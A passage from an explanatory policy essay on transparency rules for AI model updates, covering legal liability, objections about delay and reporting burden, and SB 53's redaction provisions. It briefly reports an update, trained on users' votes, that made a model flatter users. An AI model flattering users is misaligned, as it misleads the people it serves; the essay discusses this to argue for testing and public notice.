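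Kierans and colleagues argue that keeping fuller records also helps the companies, because US courts may judge them by what was reasonable and not only by what their competitors do. They cite a 1932 case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Most tugs had no radio, but the court still found a breach of the duty of care, because a radio cost little compared with the cargo lost. Testing a model for flattery with a set of prompts also costs little. A company sued today over harm from an update that made a model flatter users would find it hard to defend having no such test, and a record of its testing would help it show it had taken care.

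Opponents worry about delay. The Code suggests that evaluators need at least 20 business days for most kinds of test. OpenAI pointed its "chat-latest" alias to a new model about every 41 days in 2026, so fully assessing each one would take about two-thirds of the time between releases.

They also worry that engineers who write reports on trivial changes will have less time for safety work, and that a regulator that receives hundreds of reports may miss an important one. Anthropic supports mandatory transparency but wants "flexible, lightweight requirements" that can change as companies learn what works.

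These objections apply much more strongly to requiring a full assessment of every change than to the current Code. Under the Code, a fix that makes a model safer needs no new report, because it doesn't undermine the company's case that the model's risks are acceptable. Companies can also reuse the parts of an old assessment that still apply. OpenAI could have rolled back GPT-4o under the Code without waiting for anyone.

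The objections are also weaker against a short public notice. OpenAI could have written in an afternoon that it had added a reward signal based on users' votes and had not tested the new model for flattery. Some notices, such as those about jailbreak fixes, would have to be vague. SB 53 already lets developers remove details from transparency reports to protect public safety, cybersecurity or trade secrets. A developer that does so must say what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years.
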